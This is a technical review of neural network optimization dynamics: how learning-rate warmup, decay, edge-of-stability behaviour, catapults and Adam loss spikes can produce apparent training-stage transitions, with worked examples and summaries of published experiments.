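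This may be why averaging had a clearer advantage after the data changed. In earlier tests on the original data, averaging closely matched the result of a 100-billion-token decay at each of five starting points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens.

To fully separate the effects of new data and decay, a researcher could train four branches from one checkpoint, one for each combination of old or new data with a constant or decaying learning rate. Suppose new data alone raises a score by 1 point over the branch with old data and a constant rate, decay alone raises it by 3, and both together raise it by 6. The extra 2 points come from the interaction between the two changes, which could occur if, for instance, the model learns more from the new data at a low rate.

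### Real changes that the schedule causes

A transition caused by the learning-rate schedule can also change what the network has learned. In Li, Wei and Ma's experiment, the network began to use the patch after the learning rate fell, and would presumably have done so later if the decay had been delayed. Because the network had previously ignored this part of the image, the change was more than a reduction in jitter. To also have a Bayesian counterpart, the change would have to involve a trade-off between loss and LLC.

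Changes of this kind complicate the test in which checkpoints from both sides of a boundary are briefly trained at the same low learning rate. The earlier checkpoint might learn the patch during the test, making the two networks look alike even though they differed at the boundary. Comparing them before any further training avoids this problem, and averaging several high-rate checkpoints first would reduce the jitter in the earlier network.

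If the learning rate is raised again after the decay and the network still uses the patch long after the jitter has returned, the change doesn't depend on the low rate. If the network stops using the patch, the result is ambiguous, because a high rate could also destroy something the network had really learned.

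## Warmup and the choice of time axis

Warmup can produce a drop in loss near the start of a run, much as learning-rate decay can near the end. While the learning rate is close to zero, the network hardly changes, so the loss stays flat until the steps are large enough to lower it noticeably. Warmup also makes the step count a poor measure of how far training has progressed, which can put a bend in other curves plotted against it.

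### What warmup does

Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient. A parameter whose gradient is mostly noise therefore moves by the full learning rate η, as far as one whose gradient is strong and consistent. Later steps for the noisy parameter are shorter because noise of opposite signs cancels in the running average m. If every gradient were independent noise and β₁ were 0.9, the typical step would be η at step 1, 0.33η at step 10 and eventually 0.23η.

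Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, argue that warmup helps by keeping these early updates small. They found that early updates in small GPT models changed the direction of the weights too much. Rescaling the updates greatly reduced, and sometimes removed, the need for warmup.

Adam's bias correction also affects the early step sizes. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, removing it makes the steps 6.5 times as long at step 10 and 1.26 times as long at step 1,000. With both constants at 0.95, removing it shortens the first step to 0.22 times the learning rate and makes almost no difference by step 100. *Simplifying Adam* (Laing and Orvieto, 2025) tested both settings on a language model with 160 million parameters. At a constant learning rate, removing the correction hurt with the first setting and helped slightly with the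 second. With a 10% warmup followed by cosine decay, the best result was the same with or without the correction.

#### Too few samples

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond*, attributed the need for warmup to v, the running average of squared gradients. After one step, v is based on a single squared gradient, so a parameter whose first gradient is tiny gets a very large rescaling factor 1/√v̂. If gradients follow a normal distribution, the variance of this factor is infinite at step 1. With 5 effective samples, the variance is still over 100 times as large as with 500.

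The training loss of a transformer learning to translate German into English stayed near 10 without warmup and fell below 3 with it. Another run updated only v for the first 2,000 steps, keeping the parameters fixed, and then trained successfully without warmup. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ also prevented the failure, though the final loss was much worse.

RAdam multiplies each step by a factor that grows as v averages over more samples. With β₂ = 0.999, this factor is 0.017 at step 5, 0.22 at step 100 and 0.65 at step 1,000. A RAdam run with a constant learning rate therefore has a warmup that doesn't appear in its schedule.

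The first step still has magnitude η despite the infinite variance, because the tiny gradient that makes 1/√v̂ huge also multiplies it.

#### Too much curvature

Gradient descent with learning rate η is unstable in any direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η, so training that starts in a sharply curved region can't use a high rate immediately. In *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier without batch normalization, a common stabilizing layer. At a rate of 0.1, it diverged within three steps. When they raised the rate to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, the curvature fell gradually and training succeeded. An initialization chosen for its low curvature allowed the same rate without warmup.

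Gilmer and colleagues found that in several networks the sharpness stayed close to 2/η for much of the warmup, even when they changed the warmup's length. If the sharpness followed this limit exactly in the 1,000-step example, it would be 80 at step 250, 40 at step 500 and 20 at step 1,000, and then stop falling. With a warmup twice as long, it would reach each of these values at twice the step. The sharpness curve would bend at the end of warmup because the learning rate stops rising there.

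For Adam, the relevant quantity is the preconditioned sharpness, the largest curvature after Adam rescales each parameter. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, found that it started at around 10⁵ or 10⁶ in small networks, depending on the initialization. Their stability limit for later in training is only 38,000 at a learning rate of 0.001. They used full-batch training, where the gradient has no sampling noise, so a shortage of samples can't explain the high starting sharpness. In every network, some components of the first gradient are close to zero, and Adam magnifies the curvature in those directions.

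Starting v at random values with the same overall size as the first gradients also improved training, although those values contained no information about individual parameters. This is good evidence against the idea that v mainly needs time to become accurate. The two controls in the translation experiment, collecting 2,000 gradients and raising ε, don't settle the question, because both also lower the preconditioned sharpness by keeping the denominator from being close to zero.

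#### Longer warmups

Kalra and Barkeshli concluded that warmup matters almost entirely because it allows a higher peak learning rate. When a run was not close to failing, its final performance depended mainly on that peak and little on the length of the warmup.

Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, give a reason to revise the second part. They trained language models with 60, 100 and 350 million parameters and held the learning rate constant after warmup. The best 128,000-step runs had warmups of 30,000, 50,000 and 40,000 steps, respectively. The shortest warmup that avoided failure was often far shorter than the best one. At low peak rates, however, the models needed little or no warmup.

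Short warmups can also make runs hard to compare. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports noisy loss curves across model widths when warmup took 1–5% of training, and smoother ones at 10%.

Recent theory derives warmup from the shape of the loss. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, bound the curvature early in training by a linear function of how far the loss is above its minimum. As the loss falls, so does the bound, and a larger step becomes safe. Liu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence*, prove under related assumptions that warmup speeds up gradient descent. An optimizer could therefore adjust its warmup during the run, and *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?* (2026) reports that an adaptive schedule matched or beat the best hand-tuned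 warmup on a 210-million-parameter language model. If such a schedule responds to the loss, a drop in loss may cause the rise in learning rate that coincides with it, rather than result from that rise.

### An apparent first stage

With a linear warmup over W steps and a peak rate of η*, learning-rate time S at step t is

S = η* t²/(2W) during warmup

S = η* (t − W/2) afterwards

After a tenth of the warmup, a run has covered only 1% of the learning-rate time it will cover by the end of warmup. If the loss falls in proportion to learning-rate time and drops by 1 over the whole warmup, it has fallen by 0.01 after a tenth of the warmup and by 0.25 after half. On a plot against steps, this looks like a plateau followed by a drop.

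The plateau can occur without a saddle or an early solution, because the gradient may be large throughout while the network moves too little for the loss to change. This kind of plateau has no counterpart in the posterior, although the network may learn something real during the drop that follows.

The cause of the drop determines how it moves when the warmup gets longer. The table compares two events that need a fixed amount of learning-rate time with a third that happens when the rate reaches a fifth of its peak. The third event might mark a stability limit, if the sharpness has not changed much by then.

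| Warmup steps | Event needing 50 peak-rate steps | Event needing 5,000 peak-rate steps | Event at a fifth of the peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Step 316 | Step 5,500 | Step 200 |
| 4,000 | Step 632 | Step 7,000 | Step 800 |
| 16,000 | Step 1,265 | Step 12,649 | Step 3,200 |

If the warmup is made four times as long, the early event occurs at twice the original step, and the event that depends on the learning rate itself occurs at four times the original step. The later event occurs later by half the number of added warmup steps, provided it still falls after the warmup ends.

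A real change in the solution can follow either of the first two patterns. The closest direct evidence for the last pattern comes from Kalra and Barkeshli, who found that longer warmups delay the temporary increases in loss that occur when a rising learning rate crosses the stability limit.

### A bend caused by the axis

Researchers often plot training curves against the logarithm of the step count, because much of the change happens early. On this axis, warmup can bend a curve that would otherwise be straight. Differentiating log S with respect to log t gives a slope of 2 during warmup and

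slope = t/(t − W/2)

afterwards. For a warmup of 1,000 steps, the values are:

| Step | Learning-rate time, in peak-rate steps | Slope of log S against log t |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 125 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2.00 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 1.33 |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 1.05 |

Suppose an estimated LLC rises by 10 every time learning-rate time grows by a factor of e. The estimate is a straight line when plotted against the log of learning-rate time. When it is plotted against log steps, its slope is 20 throughout the warmup, 13.3 at step 2,000 and close to 10 by step 10,000. The second derivative of this second curve jumps from 0 to −20 at step 1,000, where warmup ends, so a method that detects stage boundaries by differentiating the curve would place one there.

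With small steps and little noise, a run without warmup would follow the same path through parameter space but reach the same points at different step counts. Its curve against log steps would have a slope of 10 throughout. The bend in the warmup run's curve therefore reflects only how quickly that run moved along the path.

### A power law in learning-rate time

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a theoretical reason to use learning-rate time and a test on real language models. The paper studies how a network learns to make confident predictions. The network scores each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For a prediction to be confident, the scores have to spread far apart.

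Let r be the typical spread of the scores. Once r is fairly large but still well below its target, the loss is proportional to 1/r, so its slope is proportional to 1/r². Gradient descent then gives

dr/dS ∝ 1/r², so r³ ∝ S and loss ∝ S^(−1/3)

When the same law is plotted against steps, its exponent is −2/3 during warmup and approaches −1/3 afterwards if the learning rate stays constant. Someone who fitted the two parts separately might conclude that the network had started learning in a different way.

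The law also appeared when they trained a one-layer network using Adam with a 1% warmup and cosine decay, and plotted the loss against learning-rate time.

They then tested four models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. The learning rate rose for the first 1% of 143,000 steps, then decayed along a cosine to a tenth of its peak. When the loss was plotted against steps, the nine checkpoints from step 2,000 onwards seemed to lie on one curve and the earlier ones on another. Warmup ended at step 1,430, between the two groups.

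When they plotted the same losses against learning-rate time, the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 fell on the same curve as the later ones, so the break near the end of warmup was largely a product of the axis. A break remained between steps 256 and 512, where the schedule doesn't change direction. They suggest that the models' predictions were not yet confident enough for the one-third law to apply, which would make this break a real change in how the loss falls.

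They judged both breaks by eye, from few checkpoints. They also subtracted a fitted constant from each model's loss and drew one line through the results for all four models. The line fit modestly better with learning-rate time (R² = 0.98) than with steps (R² = 0.93). The exponents were close to one third, and were similar for OLMo 2, another public model family.

### Where learning-rate time fails

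Learning-rate time, the running sum of the learning rates, tracks training progress accurately only when steps are small. In a direction of curvature h, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the excess loss by (1 − ηh)², so the logarithm of the excess loss falls by −2 log|1 − ηh|. When ηh is small, this is about 2ηh, so the total fall depends only on the sum of the learning rates. The approximation is about 5% too low at ηh = 0.1, but at ηh = 1.9 it gives 3.8 when the true value is 0.21.

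Topollai and Choromanska use this to explain why long warmups can help. In a direction where ηh is 1.9 at the peak rate, the log of the loss falls by 0.21 per step at the peak rate but by an average of 2.1 per step during warmup. In a direction where ηh is 0.01 at the peak rate, a warmup step makes on average half as much progress as a peak-rate step. A longer warmup therefore removes more error in steep directions but makes less progress in flat ones.

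In their language models, a run with a longer warmup was worse at first than one with a shorter warmup, but overtook it after both warmups had ended. Their quadratic model reproduces this crossing with a single minimum, so the crossing can happen without a change of solution. Their formula for language-model loss includes warmup length separately from learning-rate time.

In the one-layer network that Liu and colleagues studied, plotting loss against learning-rate time also failed to align the Adam curves for large learning rates, although those for small rates coincided. With SGD, all the curves coincided at rates from 0.01 to 10.

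Noise causes a different problem, because learning-rate time doesn't account for the loss that comes from jitter. Under the Pythia schedule, the last 10% of steps cover only about 2% of the learning-rate time. A drop from reduced jitter during those steps would look about five times as abrupt on a log axis of learning-rate time as on a log axis of steps. Changing the axis to remove a bend at the start can therefore sharpen one at the end. The one-layer runs with cosine decay did end in a sharp drop, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the network nearing its target and to the lower learning rate letting it converge.

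Noise-driven drift along a level valley floor needs a different time axis, because its speed is proportional to the square of the learning rate. A linear warmup of 1,000 steps is equivalent to 500 steps at the peak rate in learning-rate time, but it produces only as much of this drift as about 333 steps at the peak rate.

Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, makes learning-rate time even less reliable. Liu and colleagues treat Adam as gradient descent with the learning rate multiplied by an unknown constant. This fits their results, but they don't know why the multiplier should stay constant, and in one test it seemed to depend on the target. Kalra and Barkeshli observed a case where it would not stay constant. At high learning rates, the gradients spiked early in training, and v stayed large long after they had shrunk. The parameters then moved slowly while learning-rate time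 advanced at its usual speed.

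## Edge of stability and catapults

The learning rate sets how fast the parameters move and limits how sharply curved a region they can stay in. When training reaches that limit, the sharpness may stop rising, or the loss may jump and then fall, even though the data and the schedule haven't changed.

For a single parameter x with loss ½hx², where h is the curvature, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηh. With a curvature of 20 and a learning rate of 0.09, this factor is −0.8. The parameter overshoots the minimum every time but still converges. At a rate of 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and after 20 steps x is 38 times as far from the minimum as it was at the start. The distance grows whenever the factor is below −1, which gives the condition for instability already used for warmup:

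h > 2/η

In a quadratic loss with many parameters, each eigenvector of the Hessian has its own factor of this form, so stability depends on the sharpness. Momentum that retains 90% of the velocity raises the limit from 2/η to 3.8/η. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that for Adam, the limit applies to the curvature after preconditioning.

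### Sharpness that rises to the limit

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used the full gradient, so there was no minibatch noise. With squared-error loss and a learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness dipped briefly and then rose for the rest of the run without reaching its limit of 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

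At a learning rate of 0.01, the limit on sharpness is 200. The sharpness climbed to 200, and the parameters began to oscillate along the sharpest direction. About 215 steps later, the oscillation made the loss spike. A quadratic loss would have diverged, but here the loss came back down and kept falling unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues found this regime, called the edge of stability, in many architectures, including a transformer trained on text.

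The height of the plateau depends on the learning rate. Another run used a learning rate of 2/200 until the sharpness settled at 200, then cut the rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began climbing and levelled off near 300. This change is a schedule-induced transition, though someone who saw only the sharpness curve could reasonably divide the run into stages at step 6,000.

Realistic runs are likely to reach the stability limit. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image classifier with steps small enough to stay below the limit, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to stay stable throughout training. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the limit is 12.5, training took 329 steps.

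Nobody has fully explained progressive sharpening, which is weaker in very wide networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually falls near the end of training because confident predictions flatten the loss. Sharpness can therefore fall late in training without the network switching to another solution.

### Why training doesn't diverge

Damian and colleagues (2023) explained the recovery by accounting for changes in sharpness across parameter space. An oscillation of size x along the sharpest direction adds ½hx² to the loss, where h is the sharpness. This increase is smaller where the valley is wider, so the gradient gains an extra term, ½x² times the gradient of h, which pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness. Label noise causes drift along a level valley floor in much the same way, but here the oscillation comes from steps that are too long.

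Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, restate the argument as a pair of equations. To leading order, and near the limit, they are

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηhₜ) xₜ

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + η(p − ½q xₜ²)

Here p measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness h, and q is the squared length of the sharpness's gradient. Suppose η = 0.01, p = 10 and q = 10⁶. While x is tiny, h rises by 0.1 per step. If h reaches 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, so x grows tenfold in about 24 steps. The correction is proportional to x², so it grows a hundredfold in the same time and goes quickly from negligible to strong. Once x² exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁵, the correction outweighs progressive sharpening and h falls. When h drops below 200, the oscillation dies away and the cycle can start again.

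### A catapult in a two-layer network

The sharpness can also be above the limit at the very start of training. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, studied this case in a linear network with one hidden layer of N units. The network has weight vectors u and v, and its output for an input of 1 is f = u · v/√N. The only training example has an input of 1 and a target of 0, so the loss is ½f². The curvature is

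h = (|u|² + |v|²)/N

(This is the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly the output responds to the parameters. It equals the sharpness when f is zero.) Substituting the gradient steps for u and v into these definitions gives two exact updates:

fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηhₜ + η²fₜ²/N) fₜ

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + (ηfₜ²/N)(ηhₜ − 4)

In a very wide network, the terms divided by N are negligible at first, so the output shrinks when η is below 2/h₀ and grows when η is above it, where h₀ is the initial curvature. When η is between 2/h₀ and 4/h₀, the output eventually grows large enough for the second update to matter. Since ηh − 4 is negative, the curvature then falls until the output can shrink.

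The table shows the training of a network with N = 100, f₀ = 1 and h₀ = 2. The learning rate is 1.25, or 2.5/h₀, so the curvature must fall below 1.6 for training to settle.

| Step | Output f | Loss | Curvature h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −1.48 | 1.10 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.94 |
| 3 | −2.90 | 4.19 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 3.42 | 5.84 | 1.67 |
| 5 | −3.10 | 4.81 | 1.39 |
| 6 | 1.83 | 1.68 | 1.12 |
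| 7 | −0.64 | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The loss rises almost twelvefold and then returns towards zero, while the curvature halves. The output starts shrinking at step 4, slightly before the curvature crosses 1.6, because the term η²f²/N, then equal to 0.18, offsets part of the overshoot. At a learning rate of 0.5, the same network reaches a loss near zero in one step, with a curvature of 1.985. At learning rates above 4/h₀, the curvature rises along with the output and training diverges.

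Lewkowycz and colleagues named this the catapult effect and also found it in nonlinear networks, including a 28-layer image classifier. The initial rise in loss lasted fewer than ten steps. Networks with ReLU units could train at learning rates up to about 12/h₀, three times the maximum in the linear model. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) reports a similar effect for classification losses, where training also ends in a flatter minimum.

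Lewkowycz and colleagues describe the change at 2/h₀ as a phase transition. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) also compares it to a phase transition in dynamics, one that becomes sharper as the network gets wider. In both descriptions, the learning rate crosses a critical value, not the sample size or temperature.

### Averaging out the oscillation

Training at the edge of stability resembles a long series of small catapults. Each one is hard to predict, especially when several Hessian eigenvalues reach the stability limit together. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) instead predicts the average path, using a "central flow", a smooth curve through parameter space that leaves out the oscillation but keeps its lasting effect.

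When one eigenvalue is at the limit, the central flow follows

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇h)

where t counts steps and σ² is the average of x² over the oscillation. Since the sharpness stays at 2/η, the upward push from descent and the downward push from the oscillation must cancel, which gives σ² = 2p/q. The resulting path follows the gradient after removing the part that would raise the sharpness.

They tested this on a Vision Transformer, an image model, trained on part of CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue, reached its limit of 200 at about step 2,900, and the second-largest eigenvalue reached 200 at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real path throughout and predicted the size of the oscillations. Gradient flow, the path that infinitely small steps would take, drifted away from the real path once the sharpness reached the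 limit.

The flow also splits the measured loss into two parts:

average loss ≈ loss on the central flow + σ²/η

With the earlier values, the oscillation adds 2 × 10⁻⁵/0.01 = 0.002 to the loss. If the learning rate falls from 2/200 to 2/300, the oscillation shrinks to a third at every step, and nearly all of this extra loss disappears within three steps. As in the earlier example of |w|, learning-rate decay can lower the loss even when there is no minibatch noise. The loss on the central flow never rises, but it falls more slowly than it would on gradient flow from the same point. The loss curve may therefore bend when the sharpness first reaches the limit.

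In the central flow, the learning rate affects both the speed of training and the region that the parameters can enter. Learning-rate time corrects only for speed. In the 2021 experiments on the small tanh network, sharpness curves for different rates coincided when plotted against learning-rate time until each run reached its own limit, after which the runs took different paths.

The derivation is informal, and the main evidence for it is how well its predictions match real runs. The predictions become less accurate at very high learning rates and after large loss spikes, which are more common with cross-entropy. The derivation also covers only full-batch training, though the paper does derive a flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum.

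### The limit under minibatch noise

With minibatch SGD, the sharpness usually stays below 2/η, and smaller batches keep it lower. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different quantity that settles at 2/η. For each minibatch they take its own gradient g and Hessian H, and compute

batch sharpness = average of gᵀHg / average of |g|²

Batch sharpness measures the curvature of each minibatch's loss in the direction of the step that minibatch produces. In image classifiers trained with squared error, batch sharpness rose to 2/η and hovered there at every batch size tested. Ordinary sharpness stopped rising at the same time, at a lower value.

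Raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size during training caused a catapult, with a spike in the loss. Lowering the rate or enlarging the batch restarted progressive sharpening. After the rate was lowered, however, the ordinary sharpness settled below its value in runs that used the lower rate from the beginning. The plateau therefore depends on the earlier schedule as well as the current learning rate.

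Catapults also occurred at a constant learning rate and batch size, when several minibatches with unusually high curvature came in a row. The optimizer generates these transitions, so a researcher who checked only the schedule would not find their cause.

Some measurements sit at 2/η even when the curvature hasn't adjusted to the learning rate. On a quadratic loss L with Hessian H₀, one SGD step changes the average loss by

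−η|∇L|² + ½η² × average of gᵀH₀g

Once the jitter has settled, these two terms cancel on average, so the ratio of the average of gᵀH₀g to |∇L|² is about 2/η, however flat the loss is. Andreyev and Beneventano raise the learning rate to tell whether an oscillation comes only from noise or from curvature at the limit. An oscillation that comes only from noise grows a little and settles again, while curvature at the limit makes the run catapult. In their experiments, the run catapulted only when they raised the learning rate after batch sharpness had reached 2/η.

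#### Why the sharpness settles lower

Liao and colleagues explain the lower plateau by adding gradient noise to the pair of equations for x and h. The noise keeps x oscillating even when the sharpness is below 2/η. Since the sharpness stops rising when the average of x² is 2p/q, it now stops at a lower value:

sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηqs²/(4p)

Here s² is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. With the earlier values and s² = 0.04, the sharpness settles at about 190 instead of 200. Halving the batch size doubles s², and the sharpness then settles at about 180.

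They report good agreement with image classifiers, but Andreyev and Beneventano found two results that are hard to reconcile with this simple account. Under SGD, the sharpness settled well below 2/η, but it did not when they added Gaussian noise to full-batch gradients. They attribute this to differences between the minibatches' Hessians, which the added noise leaves out. They also found that no power law relates the gap to the batch size, whereas the formula makes the gap inversely proportional to batch size when p and q are fixed. This second result is weaker evidence against the account, because p and q depend on the path the run has taken. The noise experiment is a stronger reason to think that gradient variance is not the whole explanation.

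The evidence in both papers comes from image classifiers, and Andreyev and Beneventano did not analyse momentum or adaptive optimizers, so neither paper establishes these results for language models trained with Adam.

### Whether the posterior has a matching event

Both limits, 2/η at the edge of stability and 2/h₀ for a catapult, relate curvature to the learning rate, so changing the learning rate moves these events without changing the posterior.

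How much an event shifts when the learning rate is halved can help to identify whether it occurs at the edge of stability. Suppose the sharpness starts near zero and rises steadily by 10 per unit of learning-rate time (learning rate times steps). At a learning rate of 0.01, it reaches the stability limit of 200 after 2,000 steps. At 0.005, the limit is 400 and the sharpness rises half as fast per step, so it takes 8,000 steps. An event at a fixed point on the gradient-flow path would take only twice as many steps. Real sharpening is less steady, so the factor of four is only a guide.

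A plateau in sharpness and the rise after it can likewise both follow the learning-rate schedule. In a warmup-stable-decay run with a peak rate of 0.01, the sharpness might stay at 200 during the stable phase. If the rate then falls linearly to zero over 2,000 steps, the run covers 10 more units of learning-rate time, and the sharpness can rise by about 100, starting at the first step of decay. Neither the plateau nor the rise would have to correspond to anything in the posterior. The rise could also affect an estimated LLC, because the estimate depends on curvature.

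The catapult in the two-layer network clearly has no Bayesian counterpart. The loss is zero wherever u and v are perpendicular. At every such point except the origin, the loss rises quadratically in exactly one direction, so the LLC is 1/2. The catapult run and the run at a learning rate of 0.5 therefore end with the same loss and LLC. Before accounting for the prior, the flatter solution has about 1.4 times the posterior weight of the sharper one, but that ratio doesn't change with sample size. Both networks also output zero for every input, so in this model the catapult changes the curvature without changing what the network computes.

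#### When a catapult changes the solution

In larger networks, a catapult may lead to a solution that performs differently on new data. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on 512 handwritten digits and found the best accuracy at learning rates above 2/h₀. They then replaced the network at step 10 with its linear approximation, which can reweight existing features but cannot form new ones. For rates up to about 4/h₀, this approximation reached the same accuracy as the full network, so the features needed for that accuracy must already have been present at step 10, just after the catapult.

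The evidence on accuracy is mixed after accounting for slower progress at low learning rates. In one convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 for a fixed amount of learning-rate time, accuracy was the same across a wide range of rates and had no relation to curvature. In the 28-layer classifier, initial rates above 2/h₀ still did best, even though the learning rate decayed to the same final value in every run. All the runs therefore had similar noise at the end, which makes a lasting effect of the initial rate more plausible.

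Libin Zhu and colleagues (2023) also linked catapults to feature learning, in which a network changes its internal representation of the input. If a catapult causes such a change and the change persists at a low learning rate, the learned solution has gone through a transition, even though the optimizer triggered it.

The edge of stability can also have a lasting effect, because it makes runs with different learning rates take different paths. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2022) analyses a simple function on which gradient descent converges to a point whose sharpness is just below 2/η, so the learning rate η determines which minimum the run reaches.

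These cases fit the mixed verdict. A flatter minimum alone doesn't show that they also have a Bayesian counterpart, because that would require a trade-off between loss and LLC.

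## Loss spikes and slingshots in Adam

Adam can become unstable even when the learning rate is constant and the landscape hasn't changed. Its step size depends on a running average of squared gradients. When gradients stay small for long, this average shrinks and the steps get longer. The loss can then jump, sometimes to the level of random guessing, and fall again. Each jump could be mistaken for a boundary between training stages.

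### Adam's stability limit

For Adam, the stability limit applies to the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after dividing each row by that parameter's √v̂ + ε. For a single parameter with curvature h, this is h/(√v̂ + ε).

Adam's momentum changes the limit too. Suppose the preconditioner stays fixed, and let k be the preconditioned curvature in some direction. Near a minimum at zero, the updates become

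xₜ₊₁ = (1 + β₁ − η(1 − β₁)k) xₜ − β₁ xₜ₋₁

Exactly at the limit, x changes sign at every step without growing or shrinking. Setting xₜ₊₁ and xₜ₋₁ equal to −xₜ gives

k = 2(1 + β₁)/(η(1 − β₁))

Without momentum, the limit is 2/η, as for gradient descent. At β₁ = 0.9 it is 38/η, which gives the earlier figure of 38,000 at a learning rate of 0.001. Beyond the limit, momentum makes the instability grow faster. In a direction 10% above the limit, the oscillation grows by 77% per step at β₁ = 0.9, compared with 20% for gradient descent 10% above its own limit.

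Adam's real preconditioner changes at every step, so this calculation might not apply. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* by training a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with the full gradient. The preconditioned sharpness rose to the predicted limit and stayed there across a range of learning rates and values of β₁ and β₂, even at β₂ = 0.9, when the preconditioner changes quickly. With minibatches, the preconditioned sharpness settled lower, as ordinary sharpness does under SGD.

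The raw sharpness, however, kept rising. When Adam crosses its limit, the oscillation produces large gradients, which increase v. A larger v lowers the preconditioned sharpness, so training can become stable again without the parameters moving to a flatter region. Cohen and colleagues saw this cycle repeat at a low learning rate, but at a higher one the parameters moved to a flatter region, much as in a catapult. A researcher who tracks only raw sharpness could therefore miss that Adam is at its limit.

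This limit changes with the learning-rate schedule. In a translation model whose learning rate warmed up to 0.001 over 40,000 steps, the limit fell from 152,000 at step 10,000 to 38,000 at the end of warmup. The preconditioned sharpness rose to the limit or just below it, then followed it down. One version of the model became unstable late in warmup, and its loss spiked.

Learning-rate decay raises the limit. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports experiments in which the learning rate fell exponentially between steps 2,000 and 5,000. Runs that were at the limit before the decay were at the new, higher limit after it. One run that hadn't reached the limit when the decay began fell well below it and was still 5% short at the end.

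### How small gradients lead to a spike

At a learning rate of 0.001, a direction with curvature 1 and √v = 0.001 has a preconditioned curvature of 1,000, far below the limit of 38,000. If its gradients become negligible, then with β₂ = 0.999, v shrinks by 0.1% per step and √v by about half that. After roughly 7,300 steps, √v is 38 times smaller and the direction's preconditioned curvature reaches the limit.

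The parameter then starts to oscillate and its gradient grows. Adam shortens its steps when v rises, but v rises slowly because each new squared gradient has a weight of only 0.001. The gradient must exceed √v before v starts to rise, and must reach about 32 times √v to double v in a single step. While v lags, the oscillation keeps growing and the loss spikes. Eventually the large gradients raise v enough to restore stability, and the loss falls.

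Bai and colleagues demonstrated this with the loss ½x², whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Gradient descent is stable on this loss at any learning rate below 2, but Adam spiked at much lower rates, each time when η/√v̂ reached about 38. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the preconditioned curvature crossed the stability limit at step 782, but v continued to shrink until step 845, as if the gradient were zero. By then the preconditioned curvature was about 1.4 times the limit. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v tracked the gradient and the loss only oscillated.

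This result weakens the alternative explanation that spikes happen because the landscape gets sharper as the loss falls, since a loss with constant curvature can also spike. Sharpening may still contribute in real networks.

Lowering the learning rate may not prevent the problem. Bai and colleagues proved that, on the same loss, Adam without momentum must eventually violate its stability condition if β₂ is close enough to 1 and the rate decays like 1/√t, or like any other power of t that decays more slowly than 1/t. The learning rate then falls more slowly than v can shrink. A spike during a slow decay could therefore come from the optimizer's memory rather than the change in rate.

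#### Evidence from neural networks

In a network with many parameters, crossing the limit in one direction doesn't immediately raise the loss, because the loss may still be falling in others. Bai and colleagues therefore also measured the preconditioned curvature along the gradient. In a small network trained to fit a curve, the preconditioned sharpness exceeded the limit at ten steps, but the loss spiked only seven times. Each spike occurred when the curvature along the gradient also exceeded the limit.

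An 8-layer transformer with about 10 million parameters also had seven spikes. Before each one, the size of v for the embeddings and some attention weights was multiplied by 0.999003 at each step. This is almost exactly β₂ = 0.999, the factor that would apply if those gradients were zero.

The interventions support the same explanation. In a 187-million-parameter language model, lowering β₂ consistently made spikes less frequent. In a smaller network, raising ε to 0.1 at the start of a spike removed it. But the proofs cover only the one-dimensional quadratic, and Bai and colleagues expect the landscape and the preconditioner to act together in large models.

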